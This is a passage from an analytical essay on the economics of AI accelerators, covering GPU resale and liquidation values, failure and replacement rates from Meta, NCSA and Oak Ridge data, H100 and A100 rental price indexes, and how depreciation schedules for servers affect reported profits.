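The hyperscalers complicate the argument because they are far richer than the neoclouds. If a few neoclouds failed because they had borrowed too much, Microsoft or Google could afford to buy their chips. If demand for AI collapsed, the hyperscalers might still have the money, but they would also have idle chips of their own. Prices would then fall because nobody wanted more chips. This differs from the problem Shleifer and Vishny describe, and better access to credit wouldn't solve it.

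### What this implies for accelerators

Neither study covers AI chips, so applying the three attributes to them is a matter of inference.

Chips cost little to move relative to their value. The seller of the 9,600-chip cluster on eBay offered free FedEx Ground shipping, although TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* notes that moving 300 racks would take a lot of coordination and a suitable place to receive them. Kermani and Ma mention computers as an example of equipment that can be costly to move, but few computers are worth as much as a $3 million rack. Shipping costs matter more as a chip's price falls, and they matter most for the cooling and electrical systems, which owners may have to sell in place or scrap. At the aerospace plant, two large structures that buyers had to take apart sold at a discount of about 96%.

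How customized a chip is depends on who designed it. Many companies use the same Nvidia models and already have software for them, so a buyer can use a second-hand one for the same work. A chip a hyperscaler designed for its own data centers has fewer potential buyers, and they may need to adapt their programs or get the designer's help. Kermani and Ma's measure would miss this difference because any advanced chip requires a great deal of design. Nvidia's chips would look highly customized even though thousands of customers can use identical copies. The 58-point effect therefore doesn't carry over directly to chips, but the reasoning behind it suggests that Nvidia's chips should resell better than in-house ones.

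Chips are not very durable as assets, because obsolescence lowers their value long before they stop working. If chip prices fall 30% a year, a six-month liquidation costs the seller about 16% of the value. The aerospace machinery lost only about 5% a year to age. A chip seller therefore has less time to search for the best buyer. Searching could still be worthwhile, since four months of private sales at the aerospace plant brought prices about 55% higher than the auction did, and a four-month delay would cost a chip seller about 11%.

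The market for used accelerators also seems thin, meaning that buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and agreeing on a price. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* says that companies negotiate GPU rentals privately and that lenders have no good reference for residual value, though SemiAnalysis has an interest in making this claim because it sells a rental price index.

Like aircraft, Nvidia chips are standardized and easy to move, but they lose value much faster. If one neocloud failed during a boom, its lenders could reasonably hope to recover most of what equivalent computing power would cost at the time, though that may be far less than the neocloud paid. In an industry-wide slump, lenders have reason to worry about recovering only 28 or 35 cents on the dollar, but those figures don't reliably predict what chips would fetch. Chips suit their buyers' needs better than profilers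 did, which should raise the price, but the lack of buyers outside AI and the number of sellers should lower it.

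## How long accelerators keep working

Anyone who buys or repossesses used chips needs to know how much longer they will run. Data center owners seldom publish how many chips they replace, so the public evidence comes mostly from two Meta training runs, a university cluster and two government supercomputers. Quoted annual failure rates range from under 1% to 9%, mainly because the people calculating them count different things.

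### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

The best-known figure comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar work. It attributed 148 of the other 419 to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, turned those two counts into an annual failure rate:

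*(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.*

Over three years that would come to about 27%, and Shilov thought the real figure might be higher because older GPUs probably fail more often.

The arithmetic is correct, but an interruption does not necessarily mean that a GPU has permanently failed. The GPUs in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can force Meta to restart the whole job. Only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, and automated systems handled the rest. Over 90% of the run's time still went to useful training. Meta did not say how many GPUs it had to replace.

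One bad machine can also interrupt a job many times. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 (assuming eight GPUs per server). Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the top cause, accounted for only 7.4% of interruptions, partly because Meta isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Isolating a GPU doesn't repair it, though, so the lower rate doesn't show that fewer GPUs broke.

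Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a similar figure in another form, one H100 failure per 50,000 hours. The figure is useful for planning a training run, which is what Epoch AI wanted it for, but it is a poor basis for concluding that an H100 lasts 5.7 years on average. Dividing the Llama 3 run's total GPU-hours by all 419 unplanned interruptions gives almost the same number, and those interruptions include software bugs and bad network cables.

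Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, a problem known as silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The paper also warns that heavy training can expose defects that factory tests missed. Such a chip still works in a sense, but its owner may not want to use it for a large training run.

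### Six replacements in Illinois

Replacement counts are much rarer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many GPUs staff replaced in Delta, a research cluster run by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The table compares these counts with the Llama 3 figure. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

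| Record | Chip-years | What was counted | Number | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, H100 | 2,424 | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 220 | 9.1 |
| Delta, A100 | 1,099 | GPUs replaced | 4 | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100 | 243 | GPUs replaced | 2 | 0.82 |

Delta's 448 A100s also had 14,821 critical errors over the 895 days, or about 3,700 for every GPU replaced. A critical error is one that can stop a user's program and require someone to step in. Resetting the GPU or restarting the server usually fixes the problem.

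The H100 figure is uncertain because it comes from only two replacements among 608 chips in 146 days, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. The range for the A100s, roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, overlaps with this, so the data can't show that H100s fail more often.

Delta's A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s less than that, and most jobs used a single GPU. Staff noticed that one common type of error tended to appear during heavy machine learning tests, so a company that trains models around the clock could see more failures.

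Both H100s that NCSA replaced had memory problems. These chips have spare rows of memory that they substitute for rows that go bad. The H100s in Delta have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s have 40, but both are limited to 512 substitutions. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed substitutions on the H100s in 146 days and none on the A100s in a period six times as long. A chip can run out of spares, so H100s might wear out sooner this way.

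If failure rates stayed constant, 98% of chips would still be working after six years at Delta's A100 rate, about 84% at a failure rate of 3% a year, and 58% at 9%. But failure rates may rise with age, and the 895 days of data cover less than two and a half years.

### Older and longer records

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019, which gave researchers almost seven years of GPU failure data. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 of Titan's GPUs. For 3,093 of them, the first recorded failure was a double-bit error, a memory error too large for the chip to correct. Another 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the central processor. Together, these two groups make up 22% of the GPUs analyzed.

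The 22% isn't quite a death rate either, because *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as the two main errors that can lead to replacement, and they may not always have done so. Oak Ridge installed the GPUs in more than one batch, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) leaves out the newer batch because including it could have badly biased the estimates.

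Titan's data is more useful for showing how much cooling matters. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom, and GPUs in the top third failed sooner than those in the bottom third. In the published survival curves that Goedecke examines in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom third survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in the lowest positions but only somewhat above 60% in the highest.

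A fleet can have few failures for three years and then lose a substantial share of its chips in the next three, and Delta's low replacement rates don't rule this out.

Titan's successor, Summit, ran V100s from 2018 to 2024. *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, a newsletter article by Zeoli (2026), reports that 27,756 of them ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error. On Titan, the same type of error was the first failure for 16% of GPUs. Summit's record is encouraging because its chips were used much more heavily than Delta's, but it covers only one type of failure. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to replace Summit's GPUs wholesale, though a count of replacements would be stronger evidence.

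### Where "one to three years" came from

Many articles say that data center GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use. The claim goes back to October 2024, when an anonymous investor who posts as Tech Fund shared a quotation from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet. The architect thought a GPU in constant heavy use for a year or two would last three years at most. Shilov reported the claim for Tom's Hardware and said he couldn't verify the architect's identity, but found the claim plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim from the same source.

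Goedecke suspects the quotation came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. If so, the architect had a reason to sound confident. He could still be right, but he gave a rough opinion and no failure counts.

A Google spokesperson told Network World, in *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, that the comments were inaccurate and that the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards", but gave no number. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, gave more specific evidence in October 2025. He said in a conversation published as a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used.

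Vahdat's statement shows that three years isn't a hard limit, at least for TPUs. But it covers only the chips that survived, and he was describing a shortage, in which customers would prefer the newest chips but "take whatever they can get".

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division, made a similar statement about Nvidia hardware in February 2026. He said that the division had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, so even the oldest of those servers had run for less than six years. Amazon could also have replaced failed GPUs and kept the servers. Still, if most of the GPUs had failed within three years, Amazon would have needed an enormous supply of spares for a model that Nvidia no longer makes.

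### Why owners retire working chips

Cloud companies tend to withdraw a GPU model long before most of the chips have failed. Zeoli collected several examples:

- Google and Microsoft both stopped renting out Nvidia's K80 when the model was about seven years old.
- Microsoft retired the V100 in September 2025, at about eight years.
- Google shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, at about nine years.

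Zeoli says none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. The ages are counted from each model's launch, so many individual chips were younger. A V100 that Microsoft bought two years after launch would have been about six when it left the rental catalog. After a chip leaves the catalog, its owner can still sell it or use it internally.

Loss of software support is one reason to retire a GPU model. CUDA, the Nvidia platform that programs use to run on its GPUs, dropped support for the V100's generation with version 13.0 in August 2025. V100s can still run on older versions, as the $60 chips in *DumpsterCluster* did, but new AI programs will increasingly require newer ones. This limit is partly a choice, because owners could keep maintaining old software if new chips stopped arriving.

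A GPU needs a working server, so how long it stays in use also depends on spare parts for that server. In the Llama 3 training run, server parts other than GPUs, such as power supplies, network cards and drives, caused only 21 of the 419 unplanned interruptions. An owner with thousands of identical servers can also take parts from broken ones, but an owner with only a few old servers has less to salvage and may have to retire a working GPU because a cheaper component is no longer sold.

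When an owner removes a working chip, the usual reason is probably to free up power and space for a better one. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. An owner who can't get more electricity could therefore do 2.5 times as much work by replacing A100s with B100s. He argues that Summit replaced Titan for this kind of reason and that Titan could have kept running.

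Google's old TPUs look like an exception, because Vahdat said in the same conversation that Google is short of power. One possible explanation is that Google can't get new chips fast enough to replace the old ones. Another is that newer chips need more cooling than an older building can provide.

All this makes it hard to give one number for a chip's lifespan. To estimate how many chips are in use, Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years. That seems reasonable if it counts working chips that owners replace with better ones, but the records from Summit and Google suggest that many chips could physically last longer.

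### Hotter chips and liquid cooling

Most of this evidence comes from chips that ran cooler than today's. H100s draw about 700 watts and Blackwell chips up to 1,000, which is too much for air to cool efficiently, according to Network World. Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024, so the oldest are about two years old, and there don't seem to be any public counts of how many have needed replacing. Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs provides recent data, but it appears to have used H100s, judging by the type of memory in its failure counts.

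Reliability can change greatly from one GPU generation to the next, as it did on Delta. Each A100 server had an error in a GPU's small control processor about every 590 hours. On the H100s the interval was about 300 times as long, which Cui and colleagues credit to better driver software and a design that packages the GPU tightly with a CPU. However, the H100s had about three times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU over the same length of time.

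Most of that deterioration came from the H100s having more memory, and Blackwell chips have more still. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of model training on 504 GPUs, cites a figure of up to 192 gigabytes per Blackwell GPU, twice the memory of Delta's H100s. At the same error rate per gigabyte, a chip with that much memory would have uncorrectable memory errors twice as often, though better error recovery could keep its lifespan from halving.

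Liquid cooling could lengthen or shorten the life of accelerators. Titan's record suggests that cooler chips last longer, so a good liquid system might more than offset the extra heat. But it also adds pumps, seals and coolant, and experience with air-cooled chips doesn't show how well those hold up after six years. A single failure could also affect more chips, since a leak in an NVL72 rack could shut down all 72 GPUs, while a failed fan in an old server might affect eight.

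Repeated heating and cooling may affect a chip's lifespan as much as its average temperature does. Jon Peddie, an analyst who specializes in graphics hardware, told Network World that switching a chip on and off does more damage than running it steadily, because temperature changes strain the connections. Cui and colleagues list this strain among the causes of GPUs losing contact with the rest of the server. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or resumed together, changing the data center's power draw by tens of megawatts. Chips that draw more power could undergo larger temperature swings, so a rack used for training might age faster than one that answers requests at a steady rate.

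## What old accelerators rent and sell for

A working chip is worth running only while customers will pay enough to use it, and worth repossessing only if someone will buy it. H100 rental prices fell steeply for about two years, then rose through much of 2026, and several well-known executives began saying that old chips were gaining value.

### The H100's rent since 2023

Companies rent accelerators by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. On-demand customers pay a posted price and can stop at any time. Spot customers rent spare capacity at a price that varies with supply, and the cloud company can usually reclaim the chip at short notice. Contract customers commit for a few months to five years at a negotiated price, and often pay about a quarter of it in advance.

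Zeoli puts the H100's rent at more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Customers who committed for a year were paying only about $3 an hour then, judging by the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index in the table is a weighted average of rents across cloud companies and marketplaces. The one-year column shows the range of the middle half of the contract prices that SemiAnalysis found.

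| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by about 39% a year between late 2023 and July 2025, while the middle of the one-year range fell by about 21% a year between early 2023 and its low in October 2025. The chip in the earlier example, which rents for $2.50 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run, would have an economic life of 3.7 years at the first rate and 7.8 years at the second. People may disagree about how quickly chips lose value because they are looking at different contracts.

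The price of one-year contracts then rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand chips had sold out and that half the suppliers it asked had no H100s or H200s left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, which gives it a further interest in this market, but other sources report rising rents too.

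Posted prices moved later. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The most recent price for actual H100 rentals is lower. It was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, based on an index of neocloud transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 rents rose again in the week to November 28, while rents for the newer B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

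### Why the indexes disagree

The composite barely moved between July 2025 and March 2026, although prices for one-year contracts fell and then jumped. Cloud companies often leave on-demand prices unchanged for months, so when demand rises, their machines are fully rented before the price rises. An hourly index can therefore stay steady even when no chips are available. SemiAnalysis considers utilization a better guide to demand in the on-demand market, and contract prices a better guide to what most customers pay.

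Advertised prices also differ from agreed ones. In the same week that transactions averaged $2.74, the median of 36 advertised H100 rates was $3.53, or 29% more. CF Benchmarks, which publishes another H100 index, uses only suppliers' posted on-demand quotes. SemiAnalysis mixes posted prices with contract surveys and gives the hyperscalers extra weight. Both methods are valid, but whether a loan looks safe could depend on which index it is tied to.

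Price trackers' figures differ more for newer chips. UDN's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%* reports that the B200's rent rose about 30%, from $4.40 at the start of 2026 to $5.73 on September 16, according to the tracker Silicon Data. Another tracker, Ornn, had it rising 120% between January and October, according to the venture capital firm a16z, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The periods differ by only a few weeks, which can't account for the gap.

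A "B200" can also mean anything from a single chip on a marketplace to thousands of chips on a fast network. Liu Xiaolei, an analyst who helped launch a Chinese rental price index in November, listed inconsistent hardware, scattered deals and secret prices among the obstacles, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*.

SemiAnalysis' composite index excludes any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and when a source stops reporting, it temporarily carries the last price forward. These rules keep out errors, but they would probably make the index slow to register a sudden collapse in prices.

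### Six years of A100 rents

Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. Six years later the chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, a fall of 18% a year by Zeoli's calculation. He estimates that running one costs about 40 cents an hour, nearly all of it for data center space and 5 cents for electricity. If rents kept falling at 18% a year, it would make sense for owners to keep running their A100s for roughly another five to seven years, unless they had a better use for the space.

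The 18% compares one company's launch price with a range of market prices six years later, so part of the fall may come from the change of supplier. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, found A100s renting for anything from $1.29 to $3.43 an hour in early 2026. The fall is only about 3% a year if the highest of those rents is used. The true rate is probably much closer to 18%, because customers who care about price can go to the cheaper suppliers, but it is not known as precisely as a single figure implies.

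A100 rents also rose between January and October, according to the Ornn data. CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the contract to power constraints and to older buildings that suit older chips. A signed contract is better evidence than a posted rent because a customer has promised to pay, though the customer may still be unable to pay.

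### Second-hand prices

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the *DumpsterCluster* from second-hand V100s, paid $215 for each chip in May 2024 and $170 two months later. By March 2026 buyers could get the same model in bulk for $60. To describe how prices fall with age, they fitted eBay prices for V100s and A100s to the curve

*price after t months = launch price × exp(−(t ÷ τ)^β).*

Here *τ* is the age at which a chip's price has fallen to 37% of its launch price, which was 48 months for the V100 and 62 for the A100. A chip loses the same share of its value every month if *β* is 1, and a growing share as it ages if *β* is above 1. Cao and colleagues got 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, so they conclude that depreciation accelerates.

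Their own V100 purchases are evidence against this. The price fell by an average of 47% a year from $10,000 at launch in May 2018 to $215 in May 2024, then by 50% a year to $60 in March 2026, so the decline was nearly steady. The fitted curve gives about $715 for May 2024, more than three times what they paid.

The A100 curve summarizes some past listings reasonably well, but it gives implausibly low prices when extended, so it is a poor basis for lenders' forecasts. It starts at $12,000 in May 2020 and falls to about $1,900 in March 2026, which matches the listings. It then falls to about $280 in March 2027 and $10 in March 2028, when an A100 rented at today's lowest price would earn $10 above its running cost in less than a day. By September 2026 the curve was already at 7% of the launch price, while Silicon Data's figure for that month was about 25%, according to MPAK (2026), in *Доходность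 выше, чем у Bitcoin*.

Dealers ask several times as much for A100s as the bulk sellers on eBay do. The table also shows the asking price per chip for the retired 9,600-chip cluster and a Chinese black-market price from James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, assuming the usual eight chips per server.

| What was for sale | Price per A100 |
|---|---|
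| Eight chips on one used board, eBay (Philpot) | $1,800 |
| 40-gigabyte model, eBay (Cao and colleagues) | $1,900 |
| Second-hand, chip only (Cao and colleagues) | $5,800 |
| Retired cluster on eBay, with servers and racks | $6,200 |
| 40-gigabyte model, refurbished, from a dealer (Philpot) | $7,800 |
| Chinese black market, in a server (James) | up to $10,250 |
| 80-gigabyte card, from a dealer (Philpot) | $18,900 |

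Some of the gap comes from which version of the chip is being priced. An 80-gigabyte chip can hold a larger AI model than a 40-gigabyte one, and an ordinary plug-in card fits many more servers than a module that needs a dedicated Nvidia board. Cao and colleagues give two prices that differ by a factor of three. Memory is the most likely reason, since elsewhere they compare hardware using the 80-gigabyte A100.

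Condition and seller probably explain most of the remaining price differences. The refurbished and used 40-gigabyte chips differ in price by a factor of four. A dealer tests the chip, may offer a warranty and will sell just one, while a bulk buyer risks getting faulty ones. Cao and colleagues had to stress-test their V100s and keep 10% extra as spares. But according to Philpot, refurbished H100s sell for only 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones, so testing alone doesn't explain a fourfold difference. The dealer figures are also asking prices. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) quotes a Reddit commenter who put used A100s on eBay at $2,000 to $4,000. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that cheaper chips are available to people who look for them.

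The relevant prices for a lender selling thousands of repossessed A100s at once are those near the top of the table, around 16% of the chip's launch price. The lender would get the dealer's price, which is what the next buyer pays, only by doing the dealer's work itself.

An A100 bought for $1,900 and rented out continuously at $1.02 an hour would bring in its purchase price in about 11 weeks. If that were easy to do, buyers would bid the price up, so the hard part must be finding a compatible server, a powered space to put it in, and a customer.

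H100s have held more of their value, but their prices have fluctuated. Used ones sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, more than the $25,000–40,000 price of a new one. Prices then dropped sharply. By early 2026 a used server with eight H100s traded for $150,000 to $180,000, or about $19,000 to $22,500 a chip. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished server, 76% of the price of a new one.

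### Who says that old chips are gaining value

Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast on October 12 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. He was explaining why Meta owns its data centers, according to an essay by Feeley that quotes the remark. Prices for one-year contracts have risen well above their 2025 low, which supports his claim. But Meta has one of the largest fleets of Nvidia chips, and it reports higher profits if investors and auditors accept that those chips will last.

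Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Berlin that a cycle once thought to last four years probably lasts eight or more, according to Multiplayer.it. He credited software updates and the large number of possible buyers. A longer life helps Nvidia sell chips, because it can charge more for them and lenders will advance more money against them. Earlier, while promoting Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, Huang joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*. That remark also served Nvidia's interests, since it gave customers a reason to buy Blackwell.

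Elon Musk went further and told SpaceX investors that even H100s were renting for more than when they were new. Market prices don't support this. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, and the composite's mid-October price of $2.74 is less than half its level in late 2023. SpaceX may have had better terms on its own chips, but Musk has a financial interest in high rents, because the company rents out its chips on a large scale, to Anthropic and Google among others, and has borrowed $40 billion to buy more.

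In mid-September, Silicon Data valued a used B200 at 158% of its original price, about a year after the chip became widely available. Silicon Data also has an interest, though a less direct one, because its business grows if people come to see chips as assets to trade and lend against. Its product page, *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, lists resale-value data among the company's products and announces investments by Bank of America and Citi.

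The B200 is a recent chip, so the 158% figure is evidence of a shortage of new ones. Buyers would not pay 58% extra for a used B200 if Nvidia could deliver a new one next week at the launch price. The launch price is also out of date. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices in early 2026 by far more than their component costs had risen. If a B200 that cost $100 at launch would now cost $170 to replace, a used one selling for $158 has lost value compared with a new one.

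Silicon Data also says that A100s and H100s are worth far more than a three- or five-year accounting life would imply. The A100 result shows little, because both schedules value a six-year-old chip at zero and any resale price would exceed that. The H100 result means more, because the chip had lost less than half its price at an age when a five-year schedule would have written off about 70%.

### What moved the prices

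Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that obsolescence lowers a chip's value more than wear does, and the long decline of the A100 fits this. The main cause of the H100's early fall, though, was probably that the shortage of 2023 ended and more H100s arrived. About 70% of the composite's drop between late 2023 and July 2025 had happened by the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips were only starting to ship. Some customers may also have held back in anticipation of Blackwell.

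Better software works in the other direction. Musk and the investor Gavin Baker argue that an hour on an old chip is worth more than it used to be because it now produces more useful output. That holds only if customers' demand for output grows faster than its price falls, as in the earlier example of a software improvement that doubled every chip's output. Software also improves gradually, so it can't be the main reason that contract rents rose 38% in five months.

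Demand and scarcity together caused that jump. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter, as customers adopted AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots. Over the same months, memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices, and some data center companies delayed or abandoned projects. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. We can't tell from these prices how much of the increase each cause produced.

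In China, the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled, to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, after the authorities cracked down on smuggling and customs froze shipments. Some buyers turned to gaming GPUs instead. The shortage was local, since the rest of the world was still getting newer chips, but it is the best available hint of what would happen if chip production stopped everywhere while demand held up. It suggests that old accelerators would become more valuable and that their owners would take better care of them.

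Rents can diverge even between chips of the same generation. In Ornn's data, the H200's rent rose 160% between January and October, while the H100's rose only 35%. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so customers may be paying for the memory to run large AI models rather than for computing power.

### What a shortage price leaves out

A used chip can sell for a high price even if buyers expect it to lose most of its value soon. In March 2026 a second-hand H100 cost about $18,500 without a server, and on a one-year contract it could earn about $1.95 an hour after running costs. Buyers who kept it in use would recover the purchase price in about 13 months, so buying it could make sense even if they expected the chip to be nearly worthless by the summer of 2027.

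Longer contracts give a better idea of what people expect once the shortage ends. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of data center capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, recent three-year deals at another company just over $20 million, and five-year deals between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If the $18.7 million deal simply averaged the rents expected over its five years, starting from $40 million, those rents would have to fall by about 40% a year.

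That estimate is rough. Some of the five-year deals may date from before the shortage, and an owner will accept less in exchange for a guaranteed income. Silicon Data (2026) also found in April that contracts of up to three years were hardly cheaper than on-demand rentals, and sometimes more expensive. But owners' behavior is consistent with Cape Fear Advisors' figures. By September, owners were asking startups to commit for three years and pay 30–40% in advance, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. An owner who was sure that rents would keep rising would prefer short contracts, as SpaceX did.

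Musk told investors on October 20 that SpaceX was "hounded relentlessly by every hyperscaler" (Waters, 2026, *The Pump Before the Dump*). Five weeks later, as demand weakened, SpaceX reportedly cut its rents for smaller Blackwell clusters from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) adds that Anthropic was not renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

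Other suppliers were cutting prices too. SemiAnalysis reported on December 4 that contract rents for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November, in many cases for the first time. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Musk replied that prices were still rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips. In the same exchange he asked to rent GB300s himself, so he had reasons to want both high and low prices.

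One executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that prices for multi-year rentals of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen much further, by 30–40% in a few weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays this from The Information and also describes an event for trading GPU contracts where 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US housing before 2008, warned of further falls. He had earlier bought options that pay off if Nvidia's shares drop.

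A few weeks of falling rents don't amount to a slump, and H100 rents were still rising at the end of November. But the sellers at that event included AI companies trying to resell computing they had already contracted for, and this is how a shortage can turn into a glut. While chips are scarce, customers keep capacity they may not need because they fear they won't get it back. SemiAnalysis saw this in early 2026, when AI labs renewed old clusters and some tenants sublet theirs. Once customers stop worrying, they release the spare capacity, so supply grows just as demand weakens.

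The H100 composite fell 41% by late 2024 as the 2023 shortage ended, even though demand for AI was still growing fast. A fall in demand would be harder on sellers. Chips already on order would keep arriving for a while, tenants would give up capacity, and neoclouds, their lenders and perhaps some hyperscalers would all be looking for buyers at once. The 158% for B200s and the price of an A100 server in China are no guide to prices in such a slump, because both come from markets where buyers were competing for too few chips.

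An H100 costs about 40 cents an hour to run, so it would still be worth running if its rent fell to 60 cents. But a year of continuous work would then bring in about $1,750 after running costs, compared with $17,000 at the contract rents of March 2026.

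## Accounting lives, loans and purchase contracts

If rents fell that far, company accounts would be slow to show it, because depreciation follows a fixed schedule unless the fall is large enough to require a write-down. Lenders would notice sooner, because a chip may no longer earn enough to cover its loan. Buyers would still owe money under contracts for chips, buildings and cloud services signed while computing was scarce.

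### How long companies expect servers to last

The large buyers state accounting lives for servers, often together with network equipment, and not for accelerators alone.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Change in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | Cut from six years to five for some servers |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | |
| Alphabet | 6 years | |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Lengthened to 5.5 years |
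| CoreWeave | 6 years | |
| Lambda | 5 years | |
| Nebius | 4 years | |

Amazon's figures come from its accounts for 2025, which edgar.tools reproduces, and Meta's figures come from its annual report, which Hudson Labs quotes. Microsoft gives its range in its annual report for the year to June 2026. The other four come from a 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research.

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025. Meta's longer life reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. Both estimates could be honest, because Amazon rents servers to customers who can switch to newer chips, while Meta uses its own servers and can move old chips to less demanding work.

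Microsoft reports such a wide range of useful lives that outsiders can't tell which one it assumes for accelerators. Its depreciation rose from $15.2 billion to $34.3 billion in two years.

Depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, so it lags behind spending. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools (2026). Its depreciation would therefore keep rising for a while even if the company ordered nothing more.

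### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He expected owners to replace the hardware every two to three years, while the companies spread its cost over four to six (National Law Review, *The Useful Lives of GPUs*, 2025). Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate* (Shaffer, 2026), a business school case, starts from that remark.

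A longer accounting life postpones an expense without reducing it. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers every year. On a three-year schedule, its yearly depreciation charge reaches $60 billion in the third year. On a six-year schedule, the charge is $30 billion in the third year and doesn't reach $60 billion until the sixth. After that, the two schedules give the same profit. If the company then stopped buying, it would still have $150 billion to charge on the six-year schedule, compared with $60 billion on the three-year one. Longer lives therefore raise reported profits during a boom and lower them afterwards.

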